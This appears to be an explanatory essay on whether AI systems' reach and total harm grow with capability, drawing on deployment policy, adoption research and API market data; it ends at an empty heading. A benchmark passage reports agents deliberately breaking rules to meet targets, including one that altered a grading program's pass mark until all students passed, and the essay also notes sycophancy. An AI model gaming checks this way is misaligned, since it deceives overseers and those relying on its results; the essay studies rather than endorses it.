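# Does the reach of AI systems grow with their capability, and does harm grow with it?

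## The dispute over capability, reach and harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how hard a task they can do and in how many people they reach. A spam filter is a simple program that sorts the mail of whole countries, while a research model that proves theorems may have a few dozen users. People who study the risks of AI disagree about how capability and reach affect harm. The answer matters when deciding whether a company should release early, imperfect systems to the public and learn from what goes wrong, or hold them back.

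Optimists hold that a weak system can do only limited damage when it fails, so society can recover from early failures and learn from them. Critics reply that a weak system used by a billion people can do great damage through many small failures. The optimists answer that weak systems do not get a billion users, because people choose the useful ones. On this view, reach grows with capability, and so does harm. This answer can be called *recoupling*, since it ties harm back to capability.

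### The terms

A parcel service makes a handy model for the words in this dispute, several of which sound alike.

*Capability* is how hard a task a system can do. Developers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. *Reliability* is how seldom a system fails. A courier who can get a piano up five flights of stairs is more capable than one who can carry only letters, but is less reliable if the piano courier damages one load in fifty and the letter courier loses one letter in ten thousand.

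*Reach* is how many people a system affects, how often, and with what access to their accounts and decisions. A courier who visits every house in town daily and has a key to each hallway has far more reach than one who visits once a year. Some reach is *chosen use*, where people or firms decide to use the system, as when a shopper pays extra for a courier she likes. Other reach is *placed reach*, which a system gains when a company puts it into a product that people already use. Similarly, a landlord might hire one courier to deliver every tenant's parcels. That courier becomes the tenants' *default*, the option they get without choosing.

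*Failure rate* is the share of interactions in which the system does something wrong, for example one parcel in five hundred sent to the wrong address. *Severity* is the average harm done by one failure, which is small if the parcels hold socks and large if they hold insulin. Total harm is the number of people reached, times interactions per person, times failure rate, times severity. A commentary in Fortune (2022) proposed a simpler formula for false information online, which multiplies the severity of the harm to one person by the number of people affected. By this measure, a very dangerous falsehood matters much less if few people see it.

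### Affordable failures

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, has built its release policy on the first step. Under this policy, called *iterative deployment*, it releases a system to the public, watches what goes wrong, and uses the lessons in building the next one. *How we think about safety and alignment*, an OpenAI statement from about March 2025, explains the reasoning. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do all the cognitive tasks a person can, to arrive in a single jump. In that case, developers could learn little about AGI from earlier systems, and it would be prudent to treat each of those systems with more caution than its apparent power called for. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early text generator that it at first declined to release for fear of malicious use. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems.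 Each would resemble the last, so its failures would help developers anticipate the next one's, and the public would have time to adapt. On this view, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

The argument depends on lessons carrying over from one system to the next, and on the failures that teach those lessons doing little harm. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, made the second premise explicit at the TED conference in April 2025, when he described learning to build safe systems by deploying them and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low" (transcript by The Singju Post, 2025). His interviewer, Chris Anderson, objected that a good record so far is irrelevant when the technology's power is growing exponentially. Altman granted that the stakes increase and answered that a company has to care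 about safety throughout that growth.

OpenAI also does not treat the policy as permanent. It expects more powerful systems to have larger potential consequences, and it may later confine some to controlled settings or trusted users, or release tools that an AI has developed without releasing the AI itself. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it commits to changing course on continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifts. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks the company requires too much evidence of danger before withholding a system. Fortune (2025) reported that he read the March statement as favouring release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His objection is strongest where each person suffers only a little, because no single failure will then look like an immediate danger to anyone.

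Capability sets a fairly tight limit on the harm an AI system can do on its own. A chatbot that cannot write working code, for example, will not break into a bank. But a good deal of the harm a chatbot can do happens through a person who acts on its words, and capability limits that harm only loosely. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and a critic of current AI, gave American senators an example in May 2023. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he described an open-source language model that seemed to have played a role in a person's suicide and that never referred the person to human help. The causal link is uncertain. Still, the harm in such a case is as severe as it gets, and an open-source model of early 2023 was weak by any later standard.

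### Small failures, large audiences

The critics reply by considering the sum of all failures, whereas the optimists had considered one failure at a time. Altman himself put the point most briefly in his June 2025 blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, where he warned of "a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of people" (Altman, 2025). Misalignment here means that a system's behaviour departs from what people intend or value. Altman says in the same sentence that a small new capability can also do a great deal of good across so many people.

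Altman had voiced the worry before. At a summit in Dubai in February 2024, he spoke of "very subtle societal misalignments" that make things go badly wrong without anyone's ill intention (Fortune, 2024). According to the show notes to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), accidental persuasion by AI worries him more than an intentional takeover. Accidental persuasion is a nearly pure example of the critics' point, because a chatbot that shifts each user's opinions only slightly may still have a large effect on a country.

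Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that even a very small failure rate yields many failures once people use a system millions of times. At a billion answers a day, a rate of one harmful answer in a million produces a thousand harmful answers a day. He adds two ways in which matters can get worse than this multiplication suggests. A system that copies itself can carry one fault into many other systems, and competition can favour behaviour that improves performance at the expense of alignment. He is arguing against the hope that nearly perfect alignment will be good enough, so his argument applies to strong systems as much as to weak ones, provided they have a large audience.

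In the TED conversation in which Altman called the stakes relatively low, he also said that something like 10% of the world used OpenAI's systems "a lot". These positions are consistent, because the stakes can be low in one conversation without being low across all of them together. The critics have not refuted the premise that a weak system's single failure is usually small, but they have shown that this premise does not settle whether early failures are tolerable.

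Optimists reply, fairly, that small failures leave time to act. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI risks, sorts harms by severity. It sets existential harms apart because humanity could never recover from them, and so could not learn from the mistake and build better safeguards. If a system gives a thousand bad answers a day, the company can find the pattern and fix it, but only if somebody notices. Wrong drug advice leaves traces that a doctor may catch, whereas a slight, uniform push on opinion may leave none, and then the small failures keep adding up.

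### Usefulness and reach

The recoupling view holds that reach grows with capability. A system that does more is supposed to attract more users. Firms then find it worth connecting to mail, files and payments, and people who have watched it succeed trust it more and check its work less. On this view, a weak system gets none of this, so its small failures never become numerous enough to add up.

Several people have made parts of this claim in print, but only in passing, and none of them defends recoupling as a thesis in the passages cited here. Altman writes that hundreds of millions of people rely on ChatGPT every day "for increasingly important tasks". He describes the audience and the importance of the tasks as rising together, but doesn't argue that capability drives either. In 2023 he told the U.S. Senate that users may apply less of their own judgement to what models produce as the models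 improve, though he added that users are more capable than people give them credit for in such conversations. Grey and Segerie begin from AI systems that "become more capable, integrated, and widespread", and hold that more capable systems create larger-scale risks. Their introduction attributes the larger risks to new abilities, such as deception and self-copying, but doesn't explain why the audience grows.

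Altman's remarks at TED come closest to describing a mechanism. He was discussing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a person with access to that person's computer and data. In The Singju Post's transcript, he says that people won't use an agent unless they trust it not to empty their bank account or delete their files, and that a good product is a safe product. Strictly, this links reach to reliability rather than capability. If people give access only to agents that seldom fail, the most reliable agents will have the widest reach, and total harm could fall even as reach grows. But he also says that a mistake by an agent with that kind of access is "much higher stakes". The need for trust would therefore keep the failure rate down, while the access that people give to trusted agents would make each failure more severe. It is unclear from his remarks which effect is larger.

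In a rival account, a system's reach depends on its appeal. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, grant that companies engineer AI systems for wide adoption and trust, and they expect users to drop an assistant that scolds them for one that does not. They also point to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human approval to agree with a user who needs correcting. If systems win users by pleasing them, the most popular system need not be the most competent. A system placed in an existing product needs even less to gain reach, because users don't have to prefer it at all. Google's AI summaries, for example, reached people who had opened a search engine.

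Social media feeds are also an awkward case for recoupling, because they reach billions of people with ranking algorithms that cannot draft a letter or answer a question. Altman cites feeds as an example of misaligned AI, since their algorithms are very good at keeping people scrolling and do it by exploiting short-term preferences against long-term ones. Recoupling needs a measure of capability that is independent of popularity, such as benchmark scores, despite their faults. A defender could instead call a ranking algorithm highly capable at its one task, but if capability means being good at whatever wins an audience, then reach follows capability by definition and no evidence could count against the claim.

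Recoupling reach to capability would also have a drawback for optimists. If weak systems have few users, their failures do little harm, but there are few to learn from, and the rare ones that matter at scale are likely to be missed. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a trial with ten thousand users. It will appear later, when the system is capable, popular and connected to people's accounts.

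### Three claims inside recoupling

"Reach grows with capability" can mean different things, and the evidence that tests one meaning may have no bearing on another.

The *average claim* is that more capable systems tend to have more reach. Researchers can test it with usage records by checking whether systems with higher benchmark scores also have more users. A correlation would not show that capability increases reach, because popular products earn money that pays for better models, and a rich company can afford both a strong model and wide distribution. Experiments can help identify the cause if researchers vary only a system's quality or only whether it is the default. Cases in which a company replaces the model behind an existing service can also help.

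The *ceiling claim* is that a weak system cannot gain very large reach. Averages can't settle this claim, but one well-documented weak system with an enormous audience would refute it. Systems with placed reach are the obvious candidates. "Weak" has to be defined first, because nearly every popular chatbot of 2023 was weak by a fixed standard, but the leading ones were not weak compared with the best systems of the time.

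The *total-harm claim* is that harm, summed over all users, rises with capability. It is the hardest to test because it requires data on failure rates and severity as well as reach. If a system's audience doubles while its failure rate falls to a quarter, it does half the harm, other things equal, even though the average claim holds for it. Case reports show how severe one failure can be, but they do not give a failure rate, because conversations in which nothing went wrong are not reported. Studies of trust are relevant because they can show whether people catch fewer errors as systems improve. Release decisions are also relevant, because a company that offers its most capable model only to a few vetted customers limits that model's reach.

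The critics' example was a single weak system with a billion users. The average claim allows for exceptions, and one exception of that size is enough to support the critics' argument. To answer them, an optimist has to defend the ceiling claim or show directly that the total harm from weak systems stays small.

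## What reach would have to do for harm to track capability

A growing audience is not enough to make total harm rise with capability, because other quantities also change as systems improve. For one system over one week, total harm is

H = N × q × p × s

where N is the number of people the system reaches, q is the average number of interactions per person, p is the failure rate and s is the severity of an average failure. The equation holds by definition: q is interactions divided by people, p is failures divided by interactions, and s is harm divided by failures, so everything in the product cancels except harm. Access to people's accounts, which is also part of reach, enters through s.

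### Adding up the percentages

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln H = ln N + ln q + ln p + ln s

A small change in the logarithm of a quantity is almost the same as its percentage change. When capability rises by 1%, the percentage change in H is therefore roughly the sum of the percentage changes in N, q, p and s. Suppose this rise brings in 2% more people, who each use the system 1% more, while the failure rate falls by 4% and each failure does 0.5% more harm. Total harm falls by roughly 0.5%, even though more people use the system and each failure is more harmful.

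Total harm is the number of interactions (N times q) multiplied by the average harm per interaction (p times s). If better systems do less harm per interaction, total harm rises with capability only if the number of interactions grows enough to outweigh that reduction. Evidence that better systems attract more users helps estimate N, and perhaps q, but not p or s.

"One percent more capable" has no clear meaning when benchmark scores measure capability. A model that goes from 98% to 99% on a test halves its errors, while one that goes from 50% to 51% cuts them by only 2%. But rescaling the scores while keeping the models in the same order multiplies all four responses by the same factor, so it can't change whether their sum is positive or negative, which is what the dispute is about. The sign may still differ between ranges of capability, with harm rising as poor systems become usable and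 falling as good ones become dependable.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an assistant answers questions and drafts messages, and the harm from its failures can be measured in dollars. The table compares a weak assistant that people choose, a stronger rival that people choose, and the weak assistant after a company puts it in a product with a billion users.

| | People | Uses per week | Failure rate | Harm per failure | Harm per week |
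|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, chosen | 1 million | 10 | 1 in 100 | $1 | $100,000 |
| Strong, chosen | 100 million | 20 | 1 in 1,000 | $2 | $4 million |
| Weak, placed | 1 billion | 10 | 1 in 100 | $1 | $100 million |

The strong assistant fails a tenth as often as the weak one that people choose, yet it does 40 times the harm, because it has 100 times the users, twice the uses and twice the severity. Its failure rate would have to fall to 1 in 40,000 to cancel that growth. Meanwhile its average user is better off, losing 4 cents a week where a user of the weak assistant loses 10. Each person who switches makes a sensible choice, and total harm rises all the same. (Total benefit presumably rises too, but H doesn't count it.)

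So far the example fits recoupling, but it no longer does if the weak assistant is placed in the popular product. Only N changes, and total harm grows a thousandfold, to 25 times that of the strong assistant. The weak assistant would need only 40 million users to match the strong one's harm. Each of its users still loses only 10 cents a week, which is too little for most people to complain about or even notice.

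### Tendencies and limits

A strong correlation between capability and reach would not limit how many people a weak system can reach. If fifty assistants rank in the same order by capability and by audience size, their rank correlation, a measure of how well two orderings agree, is 1. If a company then puts the weakest assistant in a product so popular that it gains the largest audience, the rank correlation drops only to 0.88, which most researchers would still call strong. Reach still rises with capability on average, but the weakest assistant may now do more harm than the other 49 together.

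To defend the ceiling claim, an optimist needs a reason why no weak system's reach could pass a certain size. Users might leave, a regulator might step in, or a company might refuse to risk its name. Averages can hide the cases that matter most. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) keeps safety out of its overall score for AI agents because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could still have a good average.

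### Why useful things spread

Economists and sociologists have long studied how new technology spreads, and much of their work supports the idea that usefulness attracts users. The classic case is hybrid corn, a higher-yielding maize whose seed farmers buy from specialist producers. The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-shaped curve to data on its use in American states and crop districts:

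share of use = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is time, K is the share that use eventually approaches, b sets how fast it gets there and a sets when it takes off. The curves explained 98% or more of the variation, according to AcaWiki's *Hybrid corn*, a summary of the study. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid corn and the economics of innovation*, attributed the differences between regions to how profitable the seed was in each. For recoupling, the usefulness of AI systems would have to drive their spread in the same way.

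But adoption also depended on the decisions of breeders and seed producers. Farmers in a district could not start until breeders had developed a hybrid that suited it and seed producers had begun selling there, and Griliches traced the differences in starting dates to those two delays. The good fit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because use in the fitted curve simply rises with time, and a fad might trace the same shape. Griliches later wrote that he was not entirely happy with this, and that he had explored a model in which profitability drives the rate of adoption directly.

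People's beliefs about how useful a computer program is predict their use of it fairly well. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) asked people whether a program helped them in their work and whether it was easy to use. Ease of use correlated at 0.45 with current use in one study and at 0.59 with expected future use in another, and usefulness correlated significantly more strongly in both. His regressions suggested that ease matters partly because it makes a program seem more useful. In a companion paper, *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989), perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variation in people's intentions to use a program after 14 weeks. Those intentions correlated at 0.63 with actual use, explaining about 40% of its variation.

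These results support the average claim only if people can judge usefulness. A chatbot that gives confident wrong answers may seem more useful than one that admits it doesn't know. The results also concern people who form an intention to use a program, and someone who gets an AI summary above their search results hasn't formed one.

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers argued that an innovation spreads faster if it is better than what it replaces, fits existing habits, is simple, is easy to try and produces results that others can see. Capability mainly affects the first of these. A free chatbot in a web browser is simple and easy to try however capable it is, which may help explain why chatbots spread so fast while they still made frequent mistakes.

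### Price, bundling and network effects

All this work compares benefits with costs, so a weak system can be the better choice because it is cheaper. For a firm that sorts a million emails a day, a model that sorts 97% of them correctly may be a better buy than one that sorts 99% correctly at a hundred times the price, particularly if a misfiled email costs the firm little.

When a company bundles an assistant with a phone or an office program, everyone who uses that product counts toward the assistant's N, whatever they think of the assistant. The company still has to find the assistant useful, but it may do so because of advertising revenue or fear of a rival. People can often switch such features off, and experiments on defaults could measure how many do.

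Network effects, in which a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, can also help a weak system keep its users. Few people will leave a messaging app that all their friends use just because another app has a better assistant.

Habit can keep people from using a better model even within one product. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quoted the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan on reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer and can do many things that other models can't. Narayanan cited figures from Sam Altman showing that, about a year after such models began to appear, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users were using them on a given day. He concluded that changing one's way of working takes longer than improving a model. When some users complained that a new model had lost the personality of the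 old one, he called this "a whole new switching cost". The figures are some evidence against recoupling, because the audience was mostly for ChatGPT as a product, and only a small part of it used the more capable models.

### Where errors are costly

Danger might slow adoption, which would give optimists some of the limit they need. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also a computer scientist at Princeton, argue this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting people to use the products, and expect each stage to move at its own speed. Narayanan adds, in slides with the same title, that testing a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful.

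Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from about 50 cases in which institutions use software to make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do, for example about criminal risk or child maltreatment. Most of the programs use simple statistical methods that are decades old, and Narayanan and Kapoor found no transformers, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, among them. They think safety is a major reason, because it is hard to foresee every way a complex model might fail. They also describe a "capability-reliability gap", in which systems can do a task long before they can do it reliably, and say it has delayed both self-driving cars and AI agents.

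Outside dangerous fields, they warn against equating availability with use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. In the formula's terms, N was large and q was small. Generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, but its quick uptake is weak evidence of its usefulness because a chatbot could be free, whereas a computer was expensive.

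If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, N stays low where s is high. That would rule out the worst combination, a weak system that makes grave decisions about a billion people. It would not rule out the critics' example, in which there are a great many failures and each does little harm, because minor failures let a weak system spread. Caution also sometimes comes late. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, and hospitals adopted it before it was found to miss two-thirds of their cases.

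*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress, argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, rather than cautious institutions. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals' involvement, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Its example of haste is an untested update to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. The chatbot began calling itself "MechaHitler" and the company briefly took it down, but millions of people went on asking it factual questions afterwards.

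These figures count everyone who uses AI at all. A doctor who asks a chatbot to review a treatment plan can still catch its errors, so the survey does not show that weak systems have gained wide control over dangerous decisions. It does show that a hospital's slow approval process may not delay its doctors' use of AI. The group also objects to measuring importance by hours, since a government official could adopt a harmful policy after a single conversation with an AI. In that case q would be very small and s very large.

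In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact but accepts that it spreads slowly where safety is critical. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that an agent controlling almost every consumer device might cause catastrophic data loss, though they regard such concentration of power as a bigger problem than the accident itself. This is the case that matters for the ceiling claim, because one company would have given nearly everyone the same system, possibly a weak one.

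### Whether better systems fail less

Growing reach would do less damage if more capable systems reliably failed less often. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on web research and customer service tasks. They repeated each task five times, reworded instructions and made tools fail. The models' reliability score improved only slightly over this period, despite rapid gains in capability. The score measures how consistently an agent behaves, how well it copes with disturbances and how well it predicts its own errors. It excludes accuracy, so newer models may still fail less often than older ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

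Their separate safety measure is closer to p times s, because it multiplies the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violation. In customer service, recent leading models broke far fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. These results suggest that harm per interaction falls with capability when the tasks stay fixed, although an AI model judged the violations and there were only 26 customer service tasks. In real use the tasks don't stay fixed, because people may give a better agent harder and more consequential work.

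Other tests have mixed results. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, since revised to cover 2026 models, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave agents 40 office-style jobs in which breaking a rule was the easiest way to hit a performance target. Each job had two versions, one that demanded the target and one that only encouraged it, and a panel of AI judges decided whether the agent had deliberately broken the rules. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models broke them in 36.2% of runs, compared with 28.8% for the smaller. In Alibaba's Qwen3.6 family, the larger model broke them less often than the smaller, in 28.8% of runs compared with 43.8%.

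Two of the jobs show how extra ability can make an agent behave worse or better. In one, an agent had to grade students and report that at least 85% had passed. The smaller gpt-oss model ran the grading program, found that 71% had passed, and stopped. The larger one read the program's code, found the setting for the pass mark and tried other values until every student passed. In the other, an agent had to choose tests for a patient with severe abdominal pain and fever while keeping costs low. The smaller Qwen model left out a scan to stay under $500, while the larger one included it and accepted a bad cost score.

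The evidence that size made gpt-oss worse is weaker than the evidence that it made Qwen better. In 80 paired runs, the larger gpt-oss model did worse in ten and better in four. If size made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The larger Qwen model did better in 13 runs and worse in one, a split that would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. Both percentages are rough because the two versions of each job are not independent. Li and colleagues also compared nine model families across generations. The newer model broke the rules more often in four families and less often in five, but only two of the changes, increases for GPT and Grok, were too large to attribute to the choice of jobs. They designed the benchmark as a stress test, so its percentages are not failure rates in ordinary use. The results still give reason to doubt that p always falls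 as capability rises.

### Early failures and late ones

If reach grows with capability, early failures stay small, as optimists hope, but later failures grow in reach as well as severity. In the invented example, the strong assistant would do only $40,000 of harm a week if it had the weak assistant's original million users, two-fifths of what the weak one does. With its wider reach, it does forty times as much harm as the weak one.

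Rare failures are also hard to detect with a small audience. If a system fails with probability p in each interaction, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent interactions is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A company therefore needs about 3 million interactions to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once. A trial with 10,000 people who each use the system ten times a week would take 30 weeks to reach that number. With the strong assistant's 2 billion interactions a week, the same failure would occur about 2,000 times a week.

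Safety tests are usually far smaller than that. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the AI company Anthropic, broke no rules in the 40 jobs that Li and colleagues set, yet they calculate that its true failure rate on such jobs could be as high as 8.8%. Aviation has the same problem on a larger scale. American regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, as Rabanser and colleagues note. Proving that by observation alone would take about 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying nonstop. Regulators therefore also set design requirements, such as requiring flight-critical software to behave the same way every time.

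The number of failures a company could face depends heavily on how fast its AI system's audience grows. If a certain kind of failure hasn't occurred in n interactions, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If the system then has twice as many interactions in the next period, the company should expect at most about six such failures, few enough to investigate one by one. If the company takes the system from a million users to a billion at once, it could face about 3,000 in a period of the same length. Chosen use often grows step by step, which gives optimists a real argument for gradual release, but placed reach can jump. Even the gradual case assumes that somebody recognises the failures, that new users resemble the old ones and that the model stays the same. When a company replaces the model behind a popular product, the new model reaches the whole existing audience before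 it has built up a record of its own.

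## Which models developers and businesses use

Reach should be most likely to follow capability where buyers can compare many models side by side and switch between them in minutes, as software developers can. Their programs send text to a model and receive its answer through an application programming interface (API). Switching to another model can be as easy as changing a name in the code. The developers pick the models themselves, so this is mostly chosen use.

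### Two marketplaces and a score

Companies that sell API access charge by the *token*, a unit of text that may be a short word or part of a longer one. They count the tokens in both the prompt, which the customer sends, and the completion, which the model returns. Prompts are usually much longer than completions, because developers send whole documents or programs and get back a few paragraphs.

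*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of this market. Most of its data comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models from competing companies through one API and handled more than 100 trillion tokens in 2025. The study also uses records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, that show which models each business customer used between July 2023 and June 2025. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and young companies, whereas Azure's probably include more established firms. Azure offered fewer models, and only OpenAI's were widely used there.

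The researchers measured capability with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that combines eight benchmarks, including tests of science, coding and mathematics. They had scores for only 48.9% of the models on OpenRouter, but those models handled 87.2% of the tokens.

### Old models lose their customers

In December 2025, the ten most popular models on OpenRouter handled about 60% of its tokens. The same ten models had handled about 30% in September and none in February, before any of them had been released. Over the year, the median score, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44. GPT-4, the best model available for about a year from early 2023, scores 0.24.

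This is what the average claim predicts, but it could also happen if buyers cared only about how new a model was. The median score of newly released models was also a little over 0.4 at the end of 2025, so buyers who picked new models at random would have ended up with roughly the same median.

Prices are better evidence that buyers want capability. The cheapest model as good as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much after two years. Developers could have kept the old quality for almost nothing, but they moved to better models, and the average price they paid per token stayed fairly steady through 2025. On Azure, the share of customers using the two most popular older models fell steeply as soon as OpenAI released GPT-4o, a clear improvement, in May 2024. Each firm counts once in that share, so a few heavy users can't explain the drop.

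Very weak models also get little use, however cheap they are. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a report by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, compared what customers paid for each model with how much they used it. The table restates some of the report's usage figures as multiples of the figure for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model.

| Model | Price per million tokens | Use relative to Gemini 2.0 Flash |
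|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B Instruct | $0.05 | about 1/5,900 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.15 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | $0.39 | about 3/4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $1.96 | about 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | $34.97 | about 1/1,800 |

Qwen 2 7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, cost a third as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash but had almost no users by comparison. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute this to weaker performance, low visibility or a lack of connections to other software. Small models as a group were also losing share among *open models*, whose files anyone may download and run. These findings give some support to the ceiling claim, at least for chosen use. At the other end of the price range, GPT-5 Pro was new when the researchers collected their data, but its price alone would keep it out of most products.

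Wide availability doesn't guarantee heavy use either. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service* (2026), Li, He and colleagues examined requests for open models through AI Ping, a service that connects customers to many hosting companies. A fair number of hosts offered Alibaba's QwQ-32B, but it received little traffic. They also found that customers kept using older versions of models after newer ones came out, possibly because a firm that has tested a model in its own product has little reason to repeat the work.

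### Most use is below the frontier

At the end of 2025, the best model scored above 0.7 on the index that Demirer and colleagues used. Roughly 90% of the scored tokens went through models that scored about 0.6 or lower, at least 14% below the best one. Use on Azure was not concentrated in the best models either.

One reason is that many tasks don't need the best model. The average score was 0.51 for programming and 0.47 for science, but only 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Use was most concentrated in translation, where the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares in percent, came close to 8,000 (10,000 is a monopoly). An index that high means the leader had about 80% of the market or more. The leader was therefore probably a model of modest capability that dominated because translation was easy for it.

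A defender of recoupling could reply that this sorting keeps harm down, since a weak model fails less often on easy work. That is plausible, but buyers sort by what an answer is worth to them, and other people may bear the cost of a mistake. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million prompt tokens for work on search engine optimisation, which helps websites rank higher in search results, and $0.16 for legal work. A legal error can do far more damage than a badly ranked web page. (Legal users did adopt new models quickly, so a low price there need not mean a weak model.)

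Models with similar scores can also differ widely in price and in how much they are used. At almost any score, the most expensive model cost up to 100 times as much as the cheapest. Open models cost 87% less than closed models with the same score, yet their share of tokens was about 25% in January 2025, 45% in August and 25% again in December.

The effect of price on use is hard to measure. Across all models, Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But better models tend to cost more, which hides the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that host the same open model, and found that a 10% lower price was associated with about 11% more use. Part of that response comes from OpenRouter's software, which can automatically send requests to cheaper hosts. The comparison also covers only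 where people buy a given model, so it doesn't show how many would accept a weaker one to save money.

In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a New York University study, Lisk (2026) examined switching between models from August 2025 to February 2026. He grouped the models by company and by tier, such as flagship or value, because the prices of individual models hardly changed. When one group's price rose, demand shifted about 15 times as strongly to groups of the same type, open or closed, as to groups of the other type. A 10% price rise cut a group's own use by about 8%, or by 11% under a different assumption about how much use takes place outside OpenRouter. If Lisk is right, an open and a closed model of equal capability may hardly compete for the same customers. However, his method assumed that the division between open and closed models was the relevant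 one, so it doesn't rule out other divisions that matter as much.

### New use and replacement

Developers and businesses can use a better model for work its predecessor already did or for new work. Only new work adds interactions, so the difference matters for total harm.

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found evidence in OpenRouter's daily records from January to April 2025 that a new model can either replace use of an older one or add to total use. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of its time, mainly replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose use fell as the new model's use rose, while use of rival companies' models barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was not among the best, seems to have added to total use, since it overtook every model that Fradkin compared it with and none of them declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which topped several benchmarks, also seems to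 have added to the total, growing quickly without visibly displacing others, although Google was then offering it free with a limit on use.

These comparisons look at use before and after a release, so a large app that happened to join OpenRouter in the same week would look like new demand. A company's sales methods can also matter a lot. In August 2025, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a fast, cheap programming model, subsidised its price and made deals with coding apps, one of which offered it free. The model took a very large share of OpenRouter's traffic within a week, while use of the other leading models continued on trend. Demirer and colleagues conclude that it enlarged the market. Its reach came partly from its placement in those apps, even though developers could easily have chosen another model.

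Customers also keep using some models after better ones arrive. In April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million prompt tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark without its extended reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%, but Claude was still used more. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities that benchmarks miss, a stronger brand, or better connections to coding tools. If benchmarks missed some of Claude's qualities, its reach could still have matched its capability. A stronger brand or better tool connections would mean that reach depended on something besides capability.

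Aubakirova and colleagues found similar loyalty among early customers. About 40% of the people who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active five months later, a much higher share than among those who started later. On Azure, most firms that used several models sent more than 90% of their traffic to one of them. A model may therefore keep many of the users it gained while it was strong, even after it has fallen behind.

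### Quality and style

On the website LMArena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply, which lets researchers study people's judgement of answers apart from price and habit. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, analysed votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025. Voters generally preferred models with higher benchmark scores. He estimates that greater capability accounted for 61% of what the average user gained from the year's new models, and 71% in coding. He counts reasoning in steps and handling long texts as part of capability.

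Style mattered more when people wanted practical guidance, where tone, readability and formatting accounted for 44% to 47% of the gain. Voters liked a positive tone and strongly disliked tentative answers. Models that scored higher on coding benchmarks tended to get lower ratings for writing and casual conversation.

These votes support the average claim most strongly for technical work, where users can often check whether an answer is right. But they are only judgements of quality. Voters don't pay for the models, lose nothing by switching between them and don't use them inside other products. They are also probably more technically minded than most users.

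Style may matter even more in role-play, which made up over half of open-model use on OpenRouter in 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues think open models appeal to role-players partly because their content filters are looser. If so, the looser filters that attract these users may also let through more harmful replies.

### Cheap models take the lead in 2026

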